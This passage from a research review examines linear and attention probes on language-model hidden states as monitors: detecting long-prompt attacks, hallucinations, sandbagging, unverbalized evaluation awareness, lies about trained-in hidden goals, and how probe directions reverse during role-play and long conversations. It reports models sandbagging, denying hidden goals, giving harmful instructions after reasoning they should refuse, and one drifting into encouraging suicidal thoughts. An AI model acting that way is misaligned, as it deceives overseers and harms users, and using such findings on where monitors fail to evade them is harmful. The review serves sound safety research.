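| Mean, linear | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Peak of a running average, linear | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Best ten-token window, with learned attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
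| Learned attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Kramár and colleagues fitted two linear probes in the same way, as mean probes, but scored prompts with them differently. At test time, one averaged its scores over the whole prompt. The other kept a running average in which each new token counted for half, and took the highest value that average reached. This change alone cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1 to 1.7 per cent. The probe's direction must therefore still respond to an attack buried in a very long prompt, and the mean probe failed because averaging diluted that response.

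However, the running average flagged 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8 per cent for the mean. The error rates depend on thresholds that the researchers chose without using any long prompts. A mean probe's score falls as the amount of harmless text around an attack grows, so a lower threshold for long prompts might catch some of the attacks it missed.

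The ten-token window worked well on both short and long texts without any long training examples. A small neural network first transforms each hidden state, so the probe is not linear. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error but took 22 times as much compute.

### When averaging works

In texts of ordinary length, averaging the hidden states over all tokens is often a good choice. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used linear probes to detect responses containing claims that their source documents do not support. When they compared positions, probes on the mean hidden state over the response had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80 across four models, while the best probes on the second-to-last token reached 0.63 to 0.70. The mean probes scored higher at all 28 combinations of model and layer. With more training data and fewer effective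 weights, they reached 0.88 to 0.89 on new responses.

Averaging may work for these responses but fail in the Gemini tests partly because the texts here are much shorter. All the inputs that Rathmayr and colleagues tested, including source documents, were well under their limit of 4,096 tokens. An unsupported sentence makes up a far larger share of such a response than an attack request does of a million-token prompt. They did not test taking the maximum instead of averaging, which might have worked even better.

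In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found that averaging hidden states over generated tokens can capture more than any single token's hidden state. They gave Qwen3-14B captions of 1,024 pictures and asked it to imagine each scene. Then they checked whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to pictures with similar representations in an image model. Agreement was higher for the average over 128 generated tokens than for any one of them, including the last, even though the last can draw on all the others through attention. Mixing the averages of the first, middle and final thirds of the text also gave higher agreement than any one third, so different parts seem to carry different information about the scene.

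Averaging over the caption's own tokens didn't help, with an agreement score of 0.184 for the prompt average and 0.410 for the average over generated text. Wang, Isola and Cheung did not measure a probe's accuracy, and their target was the overall content of a scene, which most of the text is about. Their result is a good reason to average when looking for a topic or tone, but a much weaker reason when looking for a single false date.

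Reasoning falls in between, since an error may affect one step and not the rest. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared probes on a representation of each step with probes on one average over the whole text, using the same step-level labels for both. The step-level probes had an AUROC about 0.03 to 0.06 higher in three models.

A probe direction fitted at one token position can also give misleading scores at others, because hidden states at the end of a text differ systematically from those in the middle. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) fitted directions at the last token of a text, then scored every token and took the maximum. Taking the maximum did worse than scoring the last token in all six comparisons, lowering AUROC by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. Obeso and colleagues avoided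 this problem by training on every token and taking the maximum during training too.

### Judging a text and predicting it

When a probe for invented entities flags a false year, the probe's input already includes that year. To test whether the error was predictable, a researcher would have to fit the probe on hidden states from just before the year or from the end of the prompt.

Rathmayr and colleagues did test probes at the last token before the response, and got an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. But their probes used the hidden states of a separate model that processes a finished response from another model. Before the response begins, those hidden states contain no information about the generating model's internal state, so the probes can use only how difficult the request looks. The result therefore leaves open whether probes on the generating model's own hidden states would have done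 better than chance at that token.

*Confidently Wrong* is more informative on this point because its probes used the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. In all three model families, probes had a higher AUROC when they used hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens than when they used the last token of the prompt. Some of the information the probes use evidently appears, or becomes easier to read, only once the model is writing.

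*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trained probes to predict hallucinations before the answer begins. A probe with learned attention over the prompt's tokens did better than a plain linear probe, except when the answer was a single token, as in multiple-choice questions. A linear probe at one position can therefore miss some of the signals in the prompt that predict a hallucination, and it may miss more when the answer is more open-ended.

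Detectors for invented entities also work on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues trained one for each of five models, with adjusted weights, and applied each to the other models' answers. The AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the detector's own model. This small drop means that the detectors rely mostly on what the text says, but it doesn't show whether they pick up more than a careful reader of the same text could.

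A monitor can still act on probe scores computed while the model is writing. Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer difficult factual questions and replaced the answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's probe score crossed a threshold. Without the monitor, the model attempted about 80 per cent of the questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Lowering the threshold raised the share of attempted answers that were right, but cutting hallucinations substantially also removed about half of the correct answers.

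## Does a probe know more than the text already shows?

As a response gets longer, its text reveals more of the outcome. If a model solving a maths problem has just written "so the total comes to 42", a linear probe can predict the final answer almost perfectly, but so can anyone who reads that sentence. A probe whose score rises during a response may therefore only be picking up information that the text already shows.

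A probe reads hidden states that the model computes from the text and its fixed weights, so anyone who could run the model on the text would have the same information. It is more useful to compare the probe with a reader who has only the text, and researchers usually do this with a text-only baseline. The result depends on how good the baseline is. A classifier that counts words will miss an argument that a large language model could follow, so beating the classifier is much weaker evidence than beating the language model.

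Another test is to remove the revealing tokens and see how far the probe's score falls. If researchers only exclude the hidden states at those tokens from the probe's input, later hidden states can still carry the tokens' content, because attention copies it forward. If they delete the tokens and run the model again, they may also remove whatever caused the behaviour. To avoid both problems, some researchers train a model to behave in a certain way without ever mentioning that behaviour.

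### Taking out the revealing words

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* applies these tests to probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task), sycophancy and bias. The text often contained evidence of the behaviour, such as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the model's own written reasoning. Filtering out the tokens that contained this evidence lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. A good probe would keep most of its signal after the smallest of these drops but could lose almost all of it after the largest.

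The same study trained models to show a behaviour without describing it. On these models, the probes' AUROC for bias was 0.58, down from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and for sandbagging it was 0.51, down from 0.89. This left a weak signal for bias and practically none for sandbagging. But training also changes a model's hidden states, so the missing descriptions may not explain the whole drop.

Probes for malicious requests can depend even more heavily on individual words. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing highly predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that far below 0.5 means the probes usually scored harmless prompts as more malicious than malicious ones, so the remaining text must still have distinguished the two groups.

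A probe can also rely on the layout of a prompt. Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, had a language model rewrite ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as evaluations. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

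When Devbunova trained the probe on both kinds of prompt in both layouts, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2 per cent. However, all the conversational "evaluation" prompts, in both training and testing, came from a single collection of dialogues, so the probe may have relied on a new shortcut, detecting the style of that collection.

### Recognising a test without saying so

To find out whether a probe can detect evaluation awareness that the text does not show, a researcher needs to know when the model has recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its final answer when it judges that a prompt is an evaluation. The trained model rarely mentions evaluations in its reasoning. When the researchers told the model that it was not being evaluated, the rate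 of § fell below 1 per cent on every set of prompts, which suggests that the symbol means roughly what they intended.

They fitted ten linear probes on the original Qwen model and applied them unchanged to the trained one, at points before § appeared. The probes were therefore predicting future output. The best position was just before the reasoning began, where the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts:

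| Prompts | Just before the reasoning | At the start of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (requests from real users) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| BBH (a capability benchmark) | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.609 |

The probe's results varied by dataset, which the median doesn't show. It did fairly well on real users' requests but was close to guessing on the two sets designed for studying evaluation awareness. Its high scores on BBH mean little, because every prompt in that set begins with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts § better than the probe does, with an AUROC of 0.973.

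Later in the reasoning, scores for all ten probes fell to near chance on WildChat and Triggers, and ranged from 0.37 to 0.65 on EvalAwareBench. Scores did not improve as the probes were given more of the response, whereas they would have if the text were gradually revealing the outcome. Two more elaborate methods, one that translates hidden states into word probabilities and one that uses a language model to answer questions about those states, had median AUROCs of 0.717 and 0.632 at their best.

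Sampling is unlikely to explain these low scores. Whether § appeared was stable when the researchers reran a prompt, so a probe should be able to score much higher. The probes were fitted on a different version of the model, so the direction may have changed during training. Refitting them on the trained model would test this, but a refitted probe might learn to predict the symbol itself instead of the recognition that leads the model to produce it. Donnelly and colleagues kept information about the symbol's meaning out of their probes for this reason.

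### Stronger and weaker readers

Studies that predict whether an answer will be right show how much the choice of baseline matters. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) predicts reasoning errors from the hidden state of the first step alone, with an AUROC of 0.787. A classifier based on the words of that step scored 0.197 lower. The gap is large, but the test had only 89 examples, and the 95 per cent interval for the probe's AUROC ran from 0.634 to 0.840.

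In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), predictions from hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens scored 0.118 higher than those of a word-based classifier. A language model fine-tuned to read the same text was a stronger baseline, and the paper concludes that hidden states do not outperform every model that reads the text when the answers are to different questions. Some signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question, where differences in question difficulty cannot help the prediction.

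A side-by-side comparison can also mislead, because two predictors with the same score may get different examples right. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore measured what hidden states add to a combined baseline:

gain = AUROC(baseline and hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

The unusually strong baseline used the prompt, the answer, the text around it, the model's token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding hidden states to this baseline gave gains of 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the baseline also used the full response. On an open-ended task, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004.

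This experiment can't show that hidden states add less when generation is open-ended. In the open-ended task, the models had to produce catalogue numbers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as an error if its number didn't exist. The same numbers could appear in training and test data, and for Qwen a classifier that saw only the number reached an AUROC of 0.98, which left almost no room for hidden states to improve the prediction.

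Another model's hidden states are a more demanding baseline than a word counter, and Zur and colleagues also used them for comparison. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to predict whether each of three models would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no general advantage. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so a probe that predicted one model's success would mostly be right about another's too.

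Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5 per cent over the other model's on factual questions, but none in mathematics. This is good evidence that hidden states contain information specific to what a model remembers. The 5 per cent figure overstates how much a monitor would gain, though, because one model is always wrong when the other is right on these questions, so any sign that the other model will succeed leads to the wrong prediction.

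### Answers that come before the reasoning

The clearest evidence that hidden states run ahead of the text comes from models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict the final choice of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from unfinished reasoning. They compared three methods:

- a probe on the hidden states so far, with learned attention over the tokens
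- "forced answering", in which they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option
- a text monitor, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning and either named the choice it pointed to or replied that it was too early to tell

On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, long before the monitor could name an answer. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe had at least 90 per cent confidence in one option from start to finish. In one of these responses, the model wrote that it needed to recall a term from history and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction did not change.

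On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the change in accuracy during reasoning differed between the probe and the monitor. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so on the harder questions, accuracy from the text followed accuracy from the hidden states much less closely in GPT-OSS than in DeepSeek-R1.

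These results show that a model can settle on an answer before the answer appears in its reasoning, but not that the probe beats every reader of the text. The researchers let the text monitor decline to answer so that it would not solve the question itself. A strong model that did solve the question could often predict DeepSeek-R1's choice before the reasoning began, because both would be right. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens also performed near chance on this task. The successful probes had to combine information from many positions, so their results may not apply to a monitor that reads only one.

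In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located the point where the answer settles. They cut the reasoning of three smaller models after every sentence, forced an answer each time, and recorded the model's confidence in that answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Depending on the questions, the jump came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4 and 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B.

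To test whether the later reasoning still mattered, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition maths problems. Changing a fifth of the numbers before the jump left the final answer intact in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent for the same change after the jump. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. Most of the reasoning that determined the answer evidently came before the jump, but the later text still had some effect, since altering half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

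Small attention probes could detect the jump from hidden states. In GPT-OSS-20B, on maths problems like those used in training, the probe fired within two sentences after the jump in 92 per cent of cases and too early in 6 per cent. This is useful for stopping generation once the model has finished the reasoning it needs. But the jump may often come at the sentence that completes the calculation, and a careful reader could notice that sentence without a probe.

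### Will the model refuse?

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared probes more directly with text readers. They gave harmful requests to models that reason before replying, and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the reply would be safe. The reasoning is often a poor guide to the reply's safety. In one case, a model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not help, then gave instructions anyway.

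The researchers fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of each sentence of reasoning. They compared it with language models, classifiers trained on the text, and seven graduate students. With only 100 training examples, the probe did better than the students and GPT-4.1. Students who studied the labelled examples did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they relied on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

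On larger test sets, the size of the lead depended on the measure. F1 rewards a monitor for finding the safe replies without labelling unsafe ones as safe, and depends on a threshold. PR-AUC measures much the same ability over all thresholds. Both run from 0 to 100 here, and the table compares the probe with the best text reader on each measure:

| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text reader | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text reader |
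|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe had a higher F1 than the harmfulness classifiers for every model, but a clearly higher PR-AUC for only two of the five. Part of its F1 lead may come from a better threshold, since it was trained on labelled replies from the model being tested and the classifiers were not. But for s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B, the lead is substantial on both measures, so their hidden states probably contain information that the classifiers could not extract from the text.

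Chan and colleagues also applied the probe before the reasoning was complete. In two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The highest scores are therefore for predictions only a short way ahead, since the reply begins right after the reasoning and its first few words often make a refusal obvious.

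### Descriptions of hidden states in words

Some methods produce a written description of a hidden state instead of a score. They insert the hidden state into a second language model, which then answers questions about it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that the answer can come from the first model's internal state, the text that model was processing, or the second model's own knowledge. They call information privileged only if it is available from a model's internal states but not from prompting the model.

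Suppose the first model reads "United States" and the question is which currency the country uses. If the second model can recover the words "United States" from the hidden state, it can answer "dollar" from its own knowledge, whether or not the first model had retrieved that fact. The researchers compared two description methods with a baseline that received the original text and no hidden states. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the baseline and the better method were each right 64 per cent of the time, and the other method was right 38 per cent of the time. With Ministral 8B, the baseline was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 61 and 27 per cent for the two methods.

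They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states, then asked the questions about the reconstruction. This worked about as well as the better description method on most of the six kinds of question. A linear probe is less prone to the problem because it has no stored facts from which to supply the dollar. But if hidden states preserve the text well enough to rebuild it, a probe can easily detect revealing words in them.

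### The same words from two models

A reader who sees only the text cannot tell which of two models is lying if both write the same thing. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models with hidden habits, such as inventing citations, that the models denied when asked. Two kinds of probe had detected lies well when a prompt told the model to lie, but they did much worse on these models. Median balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the other. Their AUROCs fell less, to 0.75 in both cases, so some of the loss in accuracy came from thresholds for flagging a lie that no longer suited the scores. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

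*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied these models again, using far more training data and a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the network separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The two models have different weights, so their hidden states could be easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to whether the denials were true. A second test avoided this problem by comparing each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was still between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of eight models.

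These hidden states clearly distinguish cases that the visible denial does not. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the network. The information was missing from the text, but anyone who could ask the model this question and see its output probabilities could get it without the hidden states.

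### Difficulty and the choice of behaviour

Task difficulty explains some of the disagreement. If a model can recall an answer in one pass, its hidden states can contain the answer while it is still writing about the options. If it has to work the answer out, it does much of the reasoning in the text, so a probe and a reader can identify the answer at about the same time. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than difficulty. However, they discarded cases where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which probably removed many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw the largest gaps.

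How much a probe adds to the text also depends on the behaviour it predicts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusal from correctness. Refusal is a decision the model makes, so its hidden states must encode it by the time the model acts on it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent correctness at all. In that study, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best prompt-only baseline, which was within the noise. The distinction also fits the larger lead that Chan and colleagues found for refusals in some models.

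The sandbagging result in *Telling FIBS* is harder to interpret. One of the paper's eight models was trained to do badly at maths and deny it, and the network detected its false denials with an AUROC of only 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the researchers added an example of the bad performance to the conversation. The example may have revealed the behaviour to the network, but Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without it the model may not have represented its habit. If they are right, text that reveals a behaviour can also create the internal state that a probe is meant to detect, and filtering out the text would remove that state too.

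## Does a direction keep its meaning through a long conversation?

A developer who fits a probe on short texts and applies it unchanged late in a conversation assumes that its direction still means the same thing. Lampinen and colleagues tested this assumption for a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers. In Gemma 3 27B, the direction kept its meaning for general-knowledge questions but not for questions about the conversation's topic.

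### Measuring factuality partway through a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues fitted the direction on general yes-or-no questions, using logistic regression on the hidden state at the answer token. "Yes" was the factual answer as often as "No", so a probe that only detected the word "Yes" would do no better than guessing.

To take a reading during a conversation, they added a question and an answer to the end of it, as though the user had just asked and the model had just replied. They did this with both answers and computed a margin:

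margin = average score of the factual answers − average score of the non-factual answers

A positive margin means that the factual answers still score higher. Here is an invented example with one general question and one about chakras, which some spiritual traditions describe as energy centres in the body:

| Question | When | Factual answer's score | Non-factual answer's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
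| Is Paris in France? | Before the conversation | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| Is Paris in France? | After | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| Do chakras show up on X-rays? | Before | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Do chakras show up on X-rays? | After | −1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

The margin over both questions falls from 3.75 to 0.5 but stays positive, which hides the reversal on the second question. It therefore helps to compute separate margins for general questions and questions on the topic. If a conversation lowered every score by 2, the margin would not change.

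### Opposite day

The first test used a short prompt in which the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of each real answer. The prompt includes two sample replies, one of which says that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, so the model mostly followed the instruction. The factual and non-factual answers also swapped positions along the direction within a few turns.

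A direction that reverses this easily may have represented something like "the answer expected in this context", which is usually the true one, rather than truth itself. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction on both questions with no prior context and opposite-day questions, all labelled by the real facts. A direction that followed the expected answer would get the opposite-day examples wrong, so the fitting procedure had to find one that worked in both settings.

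### Consciousness and chakras

They then replayed two scripted conversations to Gemma. One, from earlier published work, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but the margin for questions on the topic became negative, even with the retrained direction. Some of the consciousness questions, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective sensations), have debatable answers, but the chakra questions are less ambiguous.

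The result was similar when the researchers reused the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies, so the reversal did not depend on the scripted replies. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Adding a final turn to the chakra conversation, in which the AI criticises its earlier claims, reversed much of the shift but did not make the margin positive.

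Stories in Gemma's context changed the margin far less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, written at the user's request, barely changed it. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed the same reversal, though somewhat more weakly. The 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts.

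### Tracking truth and tracking output

Gemma's own answers changed too. The table gives the share it got right in each context:

| Questions | No prior context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
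| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong, and the direction scored the wrong answers higher. The probe therefore failed to detect truth, but it may still have predicted Gemma's answers well. This makes the experiment much stronger evidence against using probes to detect truth than against using them to predict output.

The original direction, fitted without opposite-day examples, seems to predict output better than the retrained one. It reversed on opposite day, when Gemma answered falsely, and again on the topic questions after the conversations. It did not reverse on the general questions, which Gemma still answered correctly after those conversations. The retrained direction was fitted not to reverse with Gemma's answers on opposite day, but it did reverse with them after the conversations, so it doesn't consistently track either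 truth or output.

The scores and answers match only at the level of whole question sets. To show that the direction predicts output, the researchers would have to check whether the answer it scores highest on each question is the one Gemma gives. The probe also scores answers already in the text, so its scores are not forecasts.

One of their steering experiments used a direction from before the answer, fitted to distinguish questions answered "Yes" from those answered "No". Without prior context, pushing Gemma along this direction made "Yes" more likely, as intended. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "No" more likely on the chakra questions. On the consciousness questions, the push had roughly the same effect before and after the conversation. A direction's effect on the output can therefore also reverse, though not in every conversation.

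Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's hidden states reorganise to suit the role it is playing, without any deeper change in what it "believes". The argument between two copies fits this well, because a lasting change of belief would not reverse at every turn. The weak effect of stories also fits, because there the model is writing fiction and not speaking as a character. But they tested only a few conversations and did not establish the mechanism behind the reversal. Asking the question could also have changed the role.

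### When the user asks again

Even one more user message can make a frozen probe worse at detecting whether a model's answer is right. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted linear probes to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was right, then applied them unchanged after one more message from the user. On held-out questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.848 for first answers. After the user challenged the model with a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for the replies was 0.649.

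The most informative cases are the 81 in which the model gave a wrong answer, the user simply asked again, and the second answer was also wrong. The probe's estimated chance that the answer was right rose by 0.32 on average, although nothing had made the answer more likely to be true. Tran concludes that the score tracks whichever answer the model keeps. Part of the rise could occur because wrong answers tend to start with low scores, which have more room to rise than to fall. The score did fall when the user talked the model out of a correct answer, as it would if the probe detected truth.

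The result held for Llama-3-8B, with a rise of 0.20, but not for four other models on new questions. Even where it holds, the probe's score reflects the answer the model has just given and doesn't necessarily predict the next one. In three models, including Llama-3-8B, Tran used the score to predict which repeated errors would persist after the user supplied the correct answer, and the predictions were not clearly better than chance.

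Qwen2.5-7B still had information about correctness after the challenge, although the frozen probe no longer separated correct answers from incorrect ones. When Tran had the model judge its own answers, the probability it gave to "true" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.852 for first answers and 0.862 after the challenge.

### Playing a character

If role-play causes the reversal, asking a model to play a character with false beliefs should produce it without a long conversation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. One of the models was Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues used in their main experiments.

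Many probes seemed to work when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. But a probe could succeed on this test just by recognising the character's instructions. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same instructions, which meant that the false answer was the one the model would normally give. They also built a test in which the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it. These are AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B:

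| What the linear probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character's instructions | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.000 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.962 | 0.595 | 0.625 |
| Simple true and false statements in chat format | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.035 |
| True and false replies to identical prompts | 0.885 | 0.934 | 0.989 |
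| Simple statements plus forced false answers | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

The first probe scored best of the five on the easy test and worst when the instructions were the same. Its complete failure on the formatting test suggests that it mostly tracks whether an answer obeys the instructions. It favoured the character's false answers, which could also mean that it tracks likely output, but it still ranked the true answers higher in a separate test where a run of examples made the false answer almost certain (AUROC 0.870). Answers that obey the instructions are usually also the likely ones, so this probe could appear to predict output until the model disobeyed.

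The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its extra training examples include instructions to say "No" when the truth is "Yes", or the reverse, and each answer is labeled by the facts. This resembles Lampinen and colleagues' retraining on opposite day, but here it worked. The characters may have been an easier test, since von Klinski and colleagues used only single-turn exchanges, and they read the hidden state at a marker that ends the reply instead of at the answer itself. Even so, the probe's AUROC for a Harry Potter wizard was only 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B when both answers followed the same instructions.

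Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less movement. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and measured how a truth probe scored claims those figures would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Instructions to play a character changed what the model said but hardly changed how the probe classified these claims. Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers moved the claims' scores only 5 per cent of the way from the typical score of a false statement to that of a true one.

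In this case, a truth probe would often predict the character's statements wrongly, because the model asserts claims that the probe scores as false. The score was more informative about whether the models would defend a claim afterwards. When the researchers challenged the fine-tuned models on their claims, the models defended about 7 per cent of claims with scores one standard deviation below the mean and 27 per cent of those with scores one standard deviation above it.

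A model with broader behavioural changes showed a larger shift. In "emergent misalignment", fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In Llama, this fine-tuning moved the scores of false claims about historical atrocities 28 per cent of the way towards the typical score for true claims.

Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored statements placed in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored answers in the model's own voice. However, a check with statements in the model's turn gave similar results. Another possibility is that an instruction to play Darwin works more like a request for fiction, while in a long conversation the model takes on a role without being explicitly told to. No experiment has compared these two situations using the same model, questions and probe.

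### Where the reversal happens

A reversal can also happen between layers as the model processes a single prompt. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B either to be honest or to lie about simple facts. At each layer, they computed a direction for each instruction by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, then compared the two directions.

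The directions were nearly parallel when they first emerged. The one from the lying prompts began to turn away in the middle layers and pointed almost the opposite way by the later layers. The same happened when the model had to agree with a user's false opinion, and when it had to report whether an object was on the left or right from another person's viewpoint. The model seems to work out the ordinary answer first and then convert it into the one the task requires. If so, a frozen probe from an early layer could track truth, while the same direction at a later layer would track what the model is about to say.

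To find what causes the change, the researchers patched the outputs of individual attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Patching a few heads in the middle layers produced most of the switch to false answers and also rotated the direction, while patching randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This shows that the rotation and the lie have a common cause, but not that the rotation produces the lie.

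The same explanation doesn't seem to fit the chakra result, because the layers don't match. In Gemma, Lampinen and colleagues saw the reversal as soon as they could reliably read factuality, around layer 24 to 26 of 62, and it persisted through the later layers. They found no earlier stage where the true answers scored higher. By the end of a long conversation, the false claims are already in the text, so the model may not need to start from the ordinary answer and convert it. This is a guess, and the difference could also come from the models or the questions.

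### Movement along a direction

A probe's reading can also change because the model's behaviour has changed, even if the direction has kept its meaning. *The Assistant Axis* provides a likely example, using a direction that runs from a model's usual assistant persona to the other roles it can play. The researchers simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, and repeated this with three models and three simulated users. The models stayed near their usual persona during coding and writing help, but drifted steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

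This drift may be less cumulative than it looks. The user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall on the axis, but explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature tended to push it away from its usual persona, while practical requests tended to keep it there. A conversation full of such disclosures or demands would produce steady drift even if each message had only a brief effect.

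Some evidence suggests that the axis keeps its meaning as the model drifts. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Preventing its hidden states from moving too far along the axis made the replies less harmful. If the axis's effect had reversed, as it did for the direction Lampinen and colleagues used for steering, this limit should have made the replies more harmful. But this is a case study, and the researchers did not fit a new axis late in the conversations to check whether it pointed the same way as the original.

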